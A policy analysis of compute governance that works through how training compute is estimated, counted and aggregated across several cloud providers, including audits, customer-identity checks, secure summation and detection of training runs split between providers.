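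Developers can calculate utilisation more accurately by multiplying the tokens processed per second by the operations each token requires, then dividing by the peak rate of all the chips. But using this figure in the hardware formula makes the two methods much less independent than they look. The chips, peak rate and time cancel out, leaving 6 × parameters × tokens, which is the other method's formula. If a developer reported only half its tokens, the two estimates would still agree, though both would be half the true value. A true utilisation of 40% would appear as 20%, which is low but not implausible.

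Erben and colleagues suggest comparing the two estimates to check for under-reporting, and say that a gap of more than tenfold would be evidence of non-compliance. They acknowledge that the comparison can't detect fraud if all the inputs come from the developer. To be of much use, the check needs a utilisation figure from another source, such as telemetry (activity readings from the chips and servers themselves). Even then, a customer who rents whole machines may control the software that collects the telemetry.

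Amazon's cloud division, AWS, offers a tool that estimates compute use in two ways for customers who adapt existing models. *Navigating EU AI Act requirements for LLM fine-tuning on Amazon SageMaker AI* describes how the tool calculates one figure from the number of tokens processed and another from chip activity. The hardware figure assumes 100% utilisation, so it is an upper bound. In the sample output, for a job of 2,150 tokens that lasted about four minutes, the hardware figure is roughly 100 times the token-based one. AWS advises customers to report the lower figure. The tool runs inside the customer's own training job and only if the customer switches it on, so the result is still the customer's declaration, even though AWS wrote the software.

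Hardware records, the study's preferred method, make more sense when several providers are involved. Each provider can calculate its own share of the compute from chips and hours without learning the model's design. The parameter-based formula gives only one total for the model, so a regulator can't use it to work out how much of the training happened at provider B. It is more useful for checking the sum of the providers' figures.

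### Provisioned or used compute?

A regulator can avoid the problem of utilisation by measuring provisioned compute, which is the amount the chips could have done. It is calculated by multiplying the number of chips by their peak rate and the time the customer had them. In the three-provider example, provisioned compute is 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP over the 90 days, compared with 1.24 × 10²⁶ FLOP actually used.

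| Provider | Provisioned (FLOP) | At 60% utilisation (FLOP) | Used, at 40% (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.56 × 10²⁶ | 9.3 × 10²⁵ | 6.2 × 10²⁵ |
| B | 9.3 × 10²⁵ | 5.6 × 10²⁵ | 3.7 × 10²⁵ |
| C | 6.2 × 10²⁵ | 3.7 × 10²⁵ | 2.5 × 10²⁵ |
| Total | 3.11 × 10²⁶ | 1.87 × 10²⁶ | 1.24 × 10²⁶ |

Provisioned compute is the better figure for screening. A developer whose only chips were the 8,000 at provider C could not reach 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days of 16-bit training even at full utilisation, so the regulator would not need to ask about actual utilisation. Provisioned compute also suits a cap on capacity. It suits a strict cap on training when the regulator has no utilisation figure it trusts, because an overestimate is then safer than an underestimate.

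If a regulator used provisioned compute to enforce a limit on training compute, the developer in the example would reach 10²⁶ FLOP on the 29th day instead of the 73rd. The regulator could compensate by raising the limit to 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP of provisioned compute, which corresponds to 10²⁶ FLOP used at 40% utilization. But a developer that achieved 60% utilization could then do 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP of training under the same limit, so the rule would be looser for developers that use their chips more efficiently.

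Used compute is the fairer basis for thresholds that bring duties, and for any scheme in which firms pay for or trade what they use. The European threshold also refers to used compute. The European Commission accepts any estimation method if the developer judges the result accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. If a developer reports 1.24 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the true figure could therefore be anywhere between 8.7 × 10²⁵ and 1.61 × 10²⁶. That range hardly matters for a threshold of 10²⁵, which the developer has passed in any case, but it is too wide to show whether the developer complied with a cap of 10²⁶, even before accounting for how the errors of several providers combine.

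Neither figure measures the size of any single training run. Erben and colleagues describe a customer's total compute at a provider as only an upper bound on the size of a run, because some of the chips may have been used for other work.

### Can power readings replace the developer's figures?

Data centres already measure their electricity use, and chips draw more power when they compute. A fellow at the University of Chicago's Existential Risk Laboratory tested whether power readings could yield a FLOP count without access to the developer's code or data. *Estimating LLM training FLOPs on the Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano* describes the first attempt, on a small single-board computer. The estimates were off by an average of 4.5% across 21 workloads.

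In 2026 the researcher repeated the experiment on two Nvidia V100s, a data-centre chip that developers once used to train leading models. A test program trained transformers on random tokens in 88 configurations, running each ten times. The configurations varied in model size, model shape and text length, among other things. Software calculated the true number of operations from the sizes of the matrices that the program multiplied. The estimator used only measurements of power, memory activity and traffic between the two chips.

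Before it can estimate anything, such a method needs calibration on jobs whose compute is already known. The simplest version, with power as the only signal, amounts to:

compute ≈ (energy above idle − overhead power × time) ÷ energy per FLOP

The researcher fitted the overhead and the energy per FLOP on two-thirds of the configurations, tested the formula on the remaining third, and repeated this with 200 random divisions. The median error was 12.9% using power alone and 15.1% for a similar formula using all three signals, so the additional signals made the simple formula less accurate. A small neural network that used all three signals had the lowest median error, at 10.4%.

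Power-based estimates are accurate enough to be useful for ordinary jobs. If an estimate of the three-provider total were 12.9% too low, it would be 1.08 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which would still put the developer over the limit. The method is also more precise than assuming that utilisation is somewhere between 20% and 60%, as a regulator would otherwise have to do.

The estimates were much less accurate for workloads that the researcher designed to mislead the estimator. Median error rose to about 25% for the most effective kind, and in the worst case the estimate was 41% below the true figure. An error of that size would reduce the estimated three-provider total to 7.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, well under the limit. The neural network, which was the most accurate on ordinary jobs, was also the easiest to mislead. The same person built the estimator and designed the attacks, so the tests don't show how well a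 separate team would do at either task.

The tests on two chips show that power draw contains a good deal of information about the amount of training, even when the verifier can't see the model. They don't show how accurate the method would be on a cluster of 40,000 chips, where chips wait for data from other servers, hardware fails and several jobs run at once. All the test jobs used 16-bit numbers and the same training program, so the tests didn't cover unfamiliar software or mixed number formats. Some errors would probably cancel out over thousands of chips, but an error in the calibrated energy per FLOP would not, because it affects every chip of that type in the same direction.

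The readings also came from sensors on the chips' own boards, whereas a meter for the whole building would include power used by cooling, storage and ordinary processors. A verifier can't simply rely on the maker's power rating, because an eight-chip H100 server rated at 10.2 kW drew at most about 8.4 kW in tests, even with its chips almost fully busy. The method also depends on tamper-resistant instruments, since an accurate formula is of little use if the operator can alter the readings.

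### Which operations count as training?

Even with a perfect count of operations, one must still decide which ones belong to the model. Erben and colleagues propose a fairly narrow test, under which an operation counts if it directly updates the final model's parameters or produces training material that depends on the model's current state. Under the European Commission's broader rule, developers should count all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities, with some listed exceptions. The Commission's guidelines aren't legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act with final authority, but according to the Commission's *General FAQ*, enforcement will follow the guidelines.

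| Activity | Erben and colleagues | European Commission |
|---|---|---|
| Generating reusable synthetic data | Doesn't count | Counts, unless the data is publicly accessible |
| Reinforcement-learning rollouts | Count | Not listed, but the general rule suggests they count |
| Exploratory or discarded experiments | Don't count | Don't count |
| Training a separate teacher model for distillation | Doesn't count | Doesn't count |
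| Later fine-tuning by the same developer | Counts | Counts |
| Testing the finished model | Doesn't count | Doesn't count |

The clearest disagreement is over whether to count the compute used to generate synthetic data. One argument for excluding it is that a developer can store the data, sell it or use it for several models, much like a collection of human writing. Another is that an auditor often can't tell which model produced the data. The study acknowledges, however, that the Act's recitals favor including this compute.

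Whether a rule counts the compute used to generate training data can change the total several times over. Suppose a developer trains a model on text generated by a model of the same size and keeps one sample in ten. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so the ten samples take 20 operations per parameter for each token kept. Training on the kept sample takes another six. The European Commission would count all 26, because its rule includes discarded samples, while the study's rule would count only the six used for training.

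Reinforcement learning raises a similar question about rollouts, the attempts at a task that a model generates so that training can reward the good ones. The study does count the compute used to generate rollouts, because they come from the model in its current state and would be much less useful to another model. In its example, AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, used about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP to choose each move and only about 10¹¹ to train on it. Counting only the training step would miss more than 99% of the compute. The short parameter-based formula also undercounts compute for language models trained this way if the developer enters only the tokens that the model finally trained on.

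Discarded experiments are less controversial. The European Commission's guidelines exclude compute that improves a model only through lessons people learn from it. But if the developer later uses the parameters from an abandoned run as the starting point for another model, the guidelines add the compute that went into them. The provider's logs from the abandoned run are then needed, perhaps a year later.

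In distillation, a student model learns to imitate the outputs of a teacher model. Neither set of rules counts the compute used to train the teacher, though the study does count the compute for running a teacher whose outputs guide the student directly. A student that took 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, including the compute used to generate the teacher's answers, would stay under the European threshold even if training the teacher had taken ten times as much. The Commission can still classify such a model as a systemic risk because of its capabilities, but the student's FLOP count wouldn't bring it to anyone's attention.

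The rules for combining existing models differ even more. Suppose a developer builds a mixture of experts out of ten models that each took 10²⁵ FLOP. Erben and colleagues would normally count only the largest model, for a total of 10²⁵ FLOP, while the Commission's wording suggests adding up all ten, for a total of 10²⁶. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that developers could use their rule to hide compute, and say they would reconsider it if that happened.

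Fine-tuning can keep adding to a model's compute total after the initial training. The European Commission treats all later development by the same developer as part of the same model, even after release, and expects developers to keep monitoring the total. The additions are often small. For Llama 3.1 405B, the study puts supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from example answers, at about 1% of the compute used in the original run. But it also reports that DeepSeek-R1 used around 20% of its compute after the initial training, so an old total can go out of date.

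A firm that fine-tunes another developer's model takes on a developer's legal duties if it uses more than about a third of the compute used to train the original. If it doesn't know the original figure, the default threshold is 3.3 × 10²² FLOP, or 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a model that poses systemic risk. AWS calls this the one-third rule, but its tool applies 30% when the original figure is known. For a model trained with 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, this lowers the threshold from 5 × 10²³ to 4.5 × 10²³ FLOP.

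To limit paperwork, Erben and colleagues would let developers leave smaller activities out of detailed tracking if together they make up less than 20% of the total. They argue that this is harmless when thresholds are a factor of ten apart. The exemption would be far too large for a cap, though. In the three-provider example, 20% is 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, as much as provider C supplies.

These distinctions are hard to apply to a provider's records, because the hardware method measures all the work on a chip together. Erben and colleagues therefore advise against rules that exclude particular techniques. They say such rules might force developers to run counted and uncounted work on separate machines, which could slow training. The Commission's list contains several exclusions anyway. A workable compromise would be to count everything on the rented chips unless the developer documents why some of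 it should be excluded. The provider's figure would then be an upper bound on the counted compute, and the developer would have a reason to keep good logs.

Even that ceiling can miss some compute. A developer can buy synthetic data from another company's model over the internet, paying by the token. If the data stays private, the Commission's rule counts the compute used to generate it, but the model ran on the other company's chips, so that compute may not appear in the records of A, B or C.

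## How are several providers' records added up?

Once providers A, B and C have each worked out how much compute the developer used, adding the figures is easy (62 + 37 + 25 = 124, in units of 10²⁴ FLOP). It is harder to check that the three figures cover the same customer and the same days, and that no chip is counted in two of them. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes an audit that would supply the figures.

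### An audit of what each provider supplies

Avellar and Grunewald call it a compute provisioning audit. They designed it for a condition that the United States might attach to chip exports, such as a ceiling on the compute that a foreign cloud company may supply to customers outside the United States. The provider carries out all four steps:

1. It collects its allocation logs and its billing or usage records for the period, and links them to each customer's identifier. It adds telemetry where it has any.
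2. It calculates each customer's compute with the hardware formula. If it can't measure utilisation, it assumes a default value or infers one from power consumption.
3. It adds up all the customer's jobs and checks the result against the chip-hours it billed.
4. Twice a year, it reports each customer's total to BIS or to an accredited auditor, with the supporting records.

In the three-provider example, 20,000 chips for 90 days come to 43.2 million chip-hours at A. B has 25.9 million and C has 17.3 million. If A's invoices add up to 48 million, the extra 4.8 million chip-hours would be enough for about 6.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP at 40% utilisation. The difference may have a harmless explanation, such as reserved chips that stood idle, or it may come from a second account that nobody linked to the developer. Checking against invoices is much less useful when a company supplies computing to its own AI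 division, because there may be no invoices.

If one provider assumes 40% utilisation and another measures 32%, their compute totals shouldn't be added together. It would be better for each provider to report chip-hours, chip type, number format and utilisation separately, so that whoever adds up the records can apply the same assumptions to all of them.

Avellar and Grunewald rate the audit as novel, meaning that nobody yet uses it for export controls or in other verification systems. They rate its effectiveness as medium, because it gives meaningful assurance but a sophisticated actor could evade it. They also call it relatively invasive, by which they mean that it requires limited or remote access but not continuing access to proprietary operational data. These ratings are based on their judgement rather than on tests. The intrusiveness rating seems rather mild, since developers closely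 guard how much compute they use, and the audit involves a half-yearly list of each customer's use.

Two details of the proposal would cause problems for an aggregated limit. The first is the half-yearly reporting period. If the developer starts on 1 January, it passes 10²⁶ FLOP on 14 March, but the reports arrive after the end of June at the earliest. If the 90 days fall evenly on either side of 30 June, the three providers' reports add up to 6.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for each half-year, so neither total exceeds the limit. Reports that break the figures down by day or month would avoid this.

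The other is the suggestion to audit only customers above some number of chip-hours per quarter. If the cut-off were 20 million, provider C would not have to report the developer, and the total would fall to 9.95 × 10²⁵ FLOP, just under the limit. A customer can stay below the cut-off at any number of providers, so it has to be small compared with the limit. With a cut-off of one million chip-hours, a customer with a dozen providers could leave at most 12 million unreported, or about 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

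### What the November 2026 rule changed

Avellar and Grunewald described American export regulations as not directly covering cloud access. BIS had taken that position in 2009 and repeated it in 2014, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The November 2026 rule sets a limit that such an audit can check.

But the audit measures total FLOP over half a year, whereas the rule limits the TPP available to restricted companies. A report of 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP from provider C could mean 8,000 chips for 90 days or 80,000 chips for nine days, and the second uses ten times the capacity. The same allocation logs contain both the total and the peak, so the report would only need an extra column for the largest number of chips the customer had at any one time.

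The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that companies will need a reliable way to measure aggregate TPP across all their customers, and advises them to document their method. The rule also doesn't define the "significant volume" of compute that requires existing data centres to get a licence by February. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) suggests that anything above 12 million TPP probably counts, but a data centre just below that figure can't be certain whether it needs a licence.

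The rule does not require cloud companies to report what each customer uses, so the provisioning audit remains a proposal. The rule also removed one of the few American precedents for regular reporting. Under the Data Center Validated End User programme, approved operators had to keep inventories of their chips and report twice a year. Avellar and Grunewald cite these requirements as a model, but BIS abolished the programme along with the rest of the January 2025 framework, according to National Law Review.

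### One customer under several names

Providers' records are more reliable about how much compute a customer had than about who the customer is. Heim and colleagues judge it very difficult or impossible for customers to alter the billing data that shows what hardware they had and for how long. But customers can fake much of the information about their identity, and an accurate total for one developer requires every provider to identify that developer correctly.

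Banks have dealt with this problem for decades through know-your-customer checks. Microsoft called for something similar in AI, and Egan and Heim (2023) later worked out what it would involve in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*. Providers would convert the chip-hours they bill into total operations and check the identity of any customer above a threshold. They would record the company's registration, its directors, a unique identifier such as a tax number, and its beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control it. Where relevant, they would also ask about subletting.

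Egan and Heim suggest warnings when a customer reaches 50% and 80% of the threshold. With a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, the developer in the example reaches 62% at provider A, which triggers the first warning, but only 37% at B and 25% at C. Egan and Heim expected few such cases because they thought most customers would be far above or far below the threshold, and that developers would prefer one large cluster to chips scattered among data centres. This was reasonable in 2023, but the leading developers now use many more suppliers. Egan and Heim also recognised that customers might split their purchases, and proposed that providers share information to detect it.

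The American government took up part of the idea. In early 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers, and President Biden's executive order on AI called for reports when those customers trained highly capable models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before Commerce had issued a final rule. The plan covered only foreign customers, so it would not have produced a total for any of the five large developers in the United States. The November 2026 rule instead requires customer checks as a condition of supplying chips to data centres abroad.

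Account numbers differ between providers, so the records need a shared identifier. A tax number works within one country. The obvious candidate for international use is the Legal Entity Identifier, a 20-character code that financial firms already use to report derivatives trades. Its public records can also list a company's parent company.

The rule then has to specify which affiliates count as part of the developer. Suppose provider A's customer is the developer itself, B's is a wholly owned subsidiary, and C's is a joint venture in which the developer has a 40% stake.

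| Treatment of affiliates | Share of C's compute that counts | Total (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Count only majority-owned companies | None | 9.95 × 10²⁵ |
| Count in proportion to ownership | 40% | 1.09 × 10²⁶ |
| Count any company with a stake of at least 25% | All | 1.24 × 10²⁶ |

The 25% figure comes from the American definition of a beneficial owner that Egan and Heim cite. Using it reveals more hidden links, but if the joint venture's other owner also trains models, all of C's compute counts towards both owners' totals. Proportional counting avoids this but requires accurate shareholding data, which is not always easy to get. Egan and Heim hoped that a disclosure requirement starting in January 2024 would expose shell companies, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States.

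Ownership also doesn't reveal who benefits from the work. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the November rule covers customers that train models for a restricted company and those that only provide models to one. Data centres may have to amend their contracts to find out whether a customer does either. A limit on a developer's total would need a similar provision for contractors. Otherwise, the developer could pay an independent firm to rent the chips at provider C and do the training for it.

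### When two providers report the same chips

Suppose B leases its 12,000 chips from another cloud company, D, and both report them as used by the developer. Counting these chips twice raises the example's total from 40,000 chips to 52,000, and from 1.24 × 10²⁶ FLOP to 1.62 × 10²⁶. The licence requirement in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) covers both direct and indirect access to computing power. A company like D therefore has to consider the reseller's customer as well as the reseller, which makes double counting more likely if anyone adds the providers' figures together.

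The opposite mistake, an undercount, is more serious. B might leave the chips out because D owns them, while D leaves them out because its customer is B. The total is then 28,000 chips and 8.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which puts the developer under the limit. A developer has good reason to complain about an overcount, but none of the companies involved gains by pointing out an undercount.

#### Counting by serial number

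If each report lists the chips' serial numbers, a regulator can see that B and D have reported the same 12,000 and remove the duplicates. Avellar and Grunewald propose a central registry of serial numbers and owners. Its main purpose would be to select chips at random for return and inspection, but they point out that it would also expose inconsistencies between reports.

A registry of owners doesn't show who used a chip, and one chip can serve several customers in a day. To measure compute, the registry would need to record a customer, a start time and an end time in each entry, as well as a serial number. Replacements for broken chips wouldn't matter much, as long as the registry showed when the old chip stopped working. By Avellar and Grunewald's figures, about 0.45% of chips need replacing each year, or roughly 44 of the example's 40,000 in 90 days.

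BIS won't get such a list from the monthly reports that the November rule requires for some exports to Southeast Asia and Brazil. National Law Review's list of required details includes the parties and their ultimate parents, the product, its TPP and the quantity, but not serial numbers. If a reseller and its supplier both appear in those reports with 12,000 chips of the same type, the reports alone may not show whether there are 12,000 chips or 24,000.

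#### Counting by final user

The alternative is to count compute only where a provider supplies it to the company that runs the work. D reports renting 12,000 chips to B, and B reports renting 12,000 from D and supplying 12,000 to the developer. Whoever adds up the developer's use leaves out D's rental to B, so the total is again 40,000 chips. Comparing the two reports can also reveal errors, because if D reported 12,000 chips for that rental and B reported 9,000, at least one figure would be wrong.

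This needs no serial numbers, but the providers must know which of their customers resell. The developer may also sublet some of the 40,000 chips. If a start-up uses 5,000 of them, the developer's own compute falls to 1.09 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The developer would gain by exaggerating how much it sublets, so the start-up should have to report the same 5,000 chips as its own use.

Counting by final user is better for limiting a developer's compute. Serial numbers are more useful for limiting the chips in a country or a data centre, where it doesn't matter who runs them. A regulator could also use serial numbers to spot-check the reports of final use, without collecting 86 million chip-hours of entries for every large customer.

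### Who should do the adding?

| Design | Who sees each provider's figure | Removing duplicates | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports to a regulator | The regulator | Fairly easy | Covers only providers that the regulator has power over |
| Exchange between providers | Other providers | Possible | Reveals customers' purchases to competitors |
| Confidential sum | Only the provider itself | Providers must do it beforehand | Nobody can spot a false figure in the total |

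The simplest design is for providers to report to a regulator, which can match both parties' records of a lease, ask about a joint venture and question a provider whose figures look odd. But the regulator would then hold a file on every major developer's compute use, which would be valuable to competitors and foreign governments. The design also depends on providers taking the duty to report seriously. Egan and Heim recall that American banks largely ignored a requirement to report large cash transactions until 1985, when the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty. Reporting then rose sharply, but customers also became more evasive.

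Avellar and Grunewald think the provisioning audit would probably need a platform where cloud companies share information, because a customer could otherwise spread its work over several of them without any one company noticing. Their model is Section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act, which lets banks that register with the Treasury share information with each other about customers they suspect of money laundering or terrorist financing, and protects them from liability for doing so.

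The bank scheme is a better model for investigating evasion than for calculating totals. Banks take part voluntarily and share information because something looks suspicious. The developer in the example has done nothing to arouse suspicion at A, B or C, and if C chose not to take part, the total would be 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP too low. An aggregated limit would need a platform that every provider must join and that collects figures routinely.

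Providers already exchange some customer information with other companies to prevent fraud and reduce credit risk, Heim and colleagues report. Compute totals are more sensitive. If providers exchanged them, Google, which both sells capacity to Anthropic and competes with it, would learn how much Anthropic was buying elsewhere. Egan and Heim warn that American antitrust law may restrict such exchanges and recommend official guidance. They are somewhat encouraged by a statement from the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission that well-designed sharing of information about cybersecurity threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns, but customers' purchases are a very different kind of information from attackers' methods.

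Egan and Heim mention private set intersection, a technique that lets two companies find the customers they share without showing each other the rest of their lists. Provider A would learn that B and C also serve the developer, but not how much compute they supply, so someone would still have to add up the amounts.

### Adding figures without revealing them

Secure multi-party computation is a group of cryptographic methods that let several parties calculate a result together while each keeps its own input private. The simplest method for a sum is additive secret sharing. Each provider splits its figure into three numbers, called shares. It keeps one share and sends one to each of the other two providers.

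The arithmetic wraps round at a fixed number, much as a clock wraps round at 12. With a fixed number of 1,000, for example, 1,300 becomes 300. The fixed number has to be larger than any possible total. In units of 10²⁴ FLOP, the three providers' figures could be split like this:

| Provider and figure | Share for A | Share for B | Share for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 62 | 417 | 883 | 762 |
| B: 37 | 905 | 248 | 884 |
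| C: 25 | 136 | 571 | 318 |
| Column total, after wrapping | 458 | 702 | 964 |

Provider A picks 417 and 883 at random, then chooses 762 so that the three shares add up to 2,062, which wraps round to 62. B and C do the same with their own figures. Each provider then adds up the shares in its column and announces only the total. The three totals add up to 2,124, which wraps round to 124, so the developer used 1.24 × 10²⁶ FLOP. B has seen only one share of A's figure, 883, which is equally compatible with every figure from 0 to 999.

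Providers can use the total to learn about each other's records. Provider A can subtract its own 62 and learn that B and C supplied 62 between them. If A and C share their figures, they can work out B's exactly, and with only two providers, each would learn the other's figure from the total alone. The providers can avoid this by sending their column totals privately to a regulator, which then learns the developer's total but not how much each provider supplied. A more elaborate protocol could reveal only whether the total exceeds 100.

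If everyone follows the procedure, the result is the correct sum of the figures the providers entered, but it doesn't show that those figures are true. If C enters 0 instead of 25, the result is 99, and the developer appears just inside the limit. The shares wouldn't show which provider had lied. If D also enters the 37 that B has already entered, the result is 161. The providers therefore have to agree on customer identifiers, affiliates and resale before they start, because the secrecy prevents anyone from sorting these out afterwards. Each provider could also publish a cryptographic commitment, a sealed version of its figure that it can't change later, for an auditor to open and compare with the logs.

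Other fields already use such methods. In January 2008, about 1,200 Danish farmers traded contracts to grow sugar beet in an auction that kept their bids secret. Three organisations, including the sugar company and the growers' association, held shares of every bid and calculated the market price together. In Boston, dozens of employers have combined their payroll data in a similar way to measure the local pay gap without disclosing what any one of them pays. Both cases involved far more parties than the handful of providers that supply a large developer, so the calculation shouldn't be an obstacle. However, providers have less incentive to be truthful than the farmers, who risked a bad trade if they entered a false bid. A provider that understates a large customer's use may keep that customer.

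## Can a training run split between providers be recognised?

A correct total for the developer doesn't show whether a single training run crossed a limit. Suppose all the chips in the three-provider example were used for training. If the jobs at A, B and C trained one model, the run took 1.24 × 10²⁶ FLOP and exceeded a limit of 10²⁶. If they trained three unrelated models, the largest run took 6.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and the developer stayed well within the limit. The bills look the same in both cases, so someone has to determine which jobs trained the same model.

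A developer may split a training run between providers because no single provider has enough chips, or to keep each part below a limit. The latter is called compute structuring. The term comes from banking, where customers split large transactions to avoid triggering a report. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) sets out a way to detect it using records that cloud companies mostly keep already.

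### Flagging jobs from cloud records

The method rests on five assumptions:

1. Fewer than ten cloud providers can host the training of a leading model.
2. Providers can record each job's chips, duration, network traffic and energy use without seeing the customer's code or data.
3. Providers can check who their customers are.
4. Providers may report large jobs and their owners to one another or to a central body.
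5. Developers want to finish training within about 18 months.

The second assumption is the safest. The first is already harder to defend, since OpenAI and Anthropic alone have deals with nine suppliers between them, though Seferis and Fist say the exact number isn't important. The fourth describes something no law yet requires. Under the fifth, the method succeeds if it makes a hidden run so slow (three years or more) that the model is out of date when it is finished, even if the run is still possible.

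A first algorithm sorts jobs by total operations, throughput (operations per second) and the bandwidth between servers. It labels a job "training" if the customer declares it as such or if all three measurements reach their thresholds. Otherwise, it labels the job "potentially training" if one or two measurements reach their thresholds and "non-training" if none do. For a legal limit of 10²⁶ FLOP, Seferis and Fist suggest a threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP for a single job, because many small jobs can make up one large run.

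A second algorithm adds up the compute for all of a customer's jobs that might be training. It totals jobs that follow one another, jobs that run at the same time and exchange more than a set amount of data, and combinations of the two. If any total reaches the legal limit, or those jobs' average throughput is high enough to reach it within three or four years, the algorithm lists the customer for inspection. It includes jobs that the customer has booked but not started, so if the limit is a cap, it could flag the customer before they exceed it.

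### The method applied to three providers

For a run of 10²⁶ FLOP and a period of three years, the throughput threshold is about 1.06 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second.

| Provider | Compute (FLOP) | Throughput (FLOP per second) | Multiple of the throughput threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6.2 × 10²⁵ | 8.0 × 10¹⁸ | 7.6 |
| B | 3.7 × 10²⁵ | 4.8 × 10¹⁸ | 4.5 |
| C | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 3.2 × 10¹⁸ | 3.0 |

All three jobs are at least "potentially training". If they exchange enough data, the second algorithm adds up their compute, gets 1.24 × 10²⁶ FLOP and flags the developer. But it would flag the developer anyway, because each job alone exceeds the throughput threshold. At 40% utilisation, about 2,600 chips are enough to exceed it.

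So the method flags the developer but doesn't show whether the three jobs are one run. It would also flag a developer training three small models, or a company using 3,000 busy chips to answer users' questions. Seferis and Fist accept such false alarms because few firms can afford training on this scale and a missed run could be dangerous. That is reasonable if inspections are cheap, but every large AI developer would be on the list permanently, and inspectors would still have to find out which jobs belong together.

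The paper bases its three claims for the method on the assumptions, without a trial on real cloud records. One claim is that a customer can't get a job past the first algorithm by disguising it, because they can add fake activity but can't remove the operations that training needs. This seems right for large jobs if the thresholds are low enough.

The claim about successive jobs is also sound, because the algorithm adds up everything the customer ran that might be training. It doesn't check whether a job starts from the parameters an earlier one produced, so a year of unrelated experiments would count as one run until an inspector separated them. The total also depends on every provider recognising the same customer.

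For simultaneous jobs, the method relies on the data that passes between them. Seferis and Fist note that this fails when the parts of a training run need to exchange almost no data. One example is a mixture-of-experts model whose experts train separately before the developer combines them. How to count such a model's compute is also disputed.

### How little do the parts need to communicate?

In ordinary training on many chips, each group of chips holds a copy of the model and processes different data. After every step, the groups exchange the changes they propose to the parameters, which takes very fast connections. DiLoCo, a method that Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, makes these exchanges much rarer:

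1. Every site starts with the same parameters, θ.
2. Each of the M sites trains its own copy for H steps, ending with parameters θₘ.
3. The sites share their differences and calculate the average, Δ = (1/M) × Σ(θ − θₘ).
4. A second optimisation step uses Δ to update the shared model, and the next round begins.

Traffic between sites falls by a factor of about H, but the model copies drift apart between exchanges. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) explains that a larger H makes their average a less accurate estimate of the update that constant communication would have produced.

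When Seferis and Fist assessed the method, they had evidence from models of up to a billion parameters. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 72 billion parameters, trained over ordinary internet connections on about 1.1 trillion tokens. The run had at least 70 participants, and an average of about 17 contributed to each round. Each was expected to have at least eight Nvidia B200s. In each round they computed for 20 minutes, then communicated for about 70 seconds, so the chips were computing 94.5% of the time. The figure was about 82% for INTELLECT-1, an earlier model with 10 billion parameters.

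Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 65.6% for Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, which was trained on nearly twice as much data. Covenant-72B did worse on some other tests, and LLaMA-2 dates from 2023. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison also doesn't separate the effects of the training method from those of the different data.

Training Covenant-72B took about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly a twentieth of the European threshold and a two-hundredth of the Californian one. In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) calls it the largest published run based on DiLoCo. 0G Labs (2026) disputes Covenant's record, saying it trained a 107-billion-parameter model in July 2025. This doesn't establish that the 0G Labs run came closer to a legal threshold, because training compute doesn't depend on model size alone.

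Google has a different reason to loosen the connections between groups of chips, which is to keep training when some chips fail. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) describes a version in which the other groups continue at their own pace when one fails. In a simulation of 2.4 million chips, 16 such groups spent 86% of the cluster's time on useful work, compared with 40% for a conventional run that could drop failed chips and continue with fewer. The real experiments used thousands of chips, and the models performed about as well as conventionally trained ones.

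Seferis and Fist expected regular data exchanges to reveal a split run, but newer versions of split training are harder to detect because they send the model in pieces and don't wait for every group. Traffic between sites is also becoming normal, so a training job that sends data elsewhere is not suspicious in itself. According to Tom's Hardware's *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters*, operators are linking data centres across campuses and regions because single sites lack the power, cooling or space.

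#### Setting the data threshold

Seferis and Fist thought a split run would remain detectable even if its traffic fell a thousandfold or more. The Covenant-72B run exchanged data only every 30 steps and compressed it more than 146-fold, which together cut traffic about 4,400-fold.

In an ordinary run, a site training a model with 400 billion parameters would send 1.6 terabytes per step at four bytes per parameter, or 160,000 terabytes over 100,000 steps. With Covenant's methods, it would send about 37 terabytes in all. The paper suggests setting the data threshold a few orders of magnitude below the ordinary figure. The algorithm would connect the jobs if the threshold were 10,000 times lower (16 terabytes), but not if it were 1,000 times lower (160 terabytes).

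But 16 terabytes is only the size of ten full copies of this model. A developer that keeps backups with a second provider could transfer more than that in an ordinary quarter. This much traffic is therefore a reason to ask questions, but it is weak evidence that two jobs belong to the same training run.

#### What does splitting a run cost?

Rahman models training across many sites, each too small to require registration under the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty. The model multiplies the compute performed by an efficiency factor to find how much compute a single cluster would need for the same result. Long gaps between exchanges reduce efficiency by about 2% to 10%, and compression reduces it by about 1%. Averaging many copies causes the main loss, from 10% to 85%.

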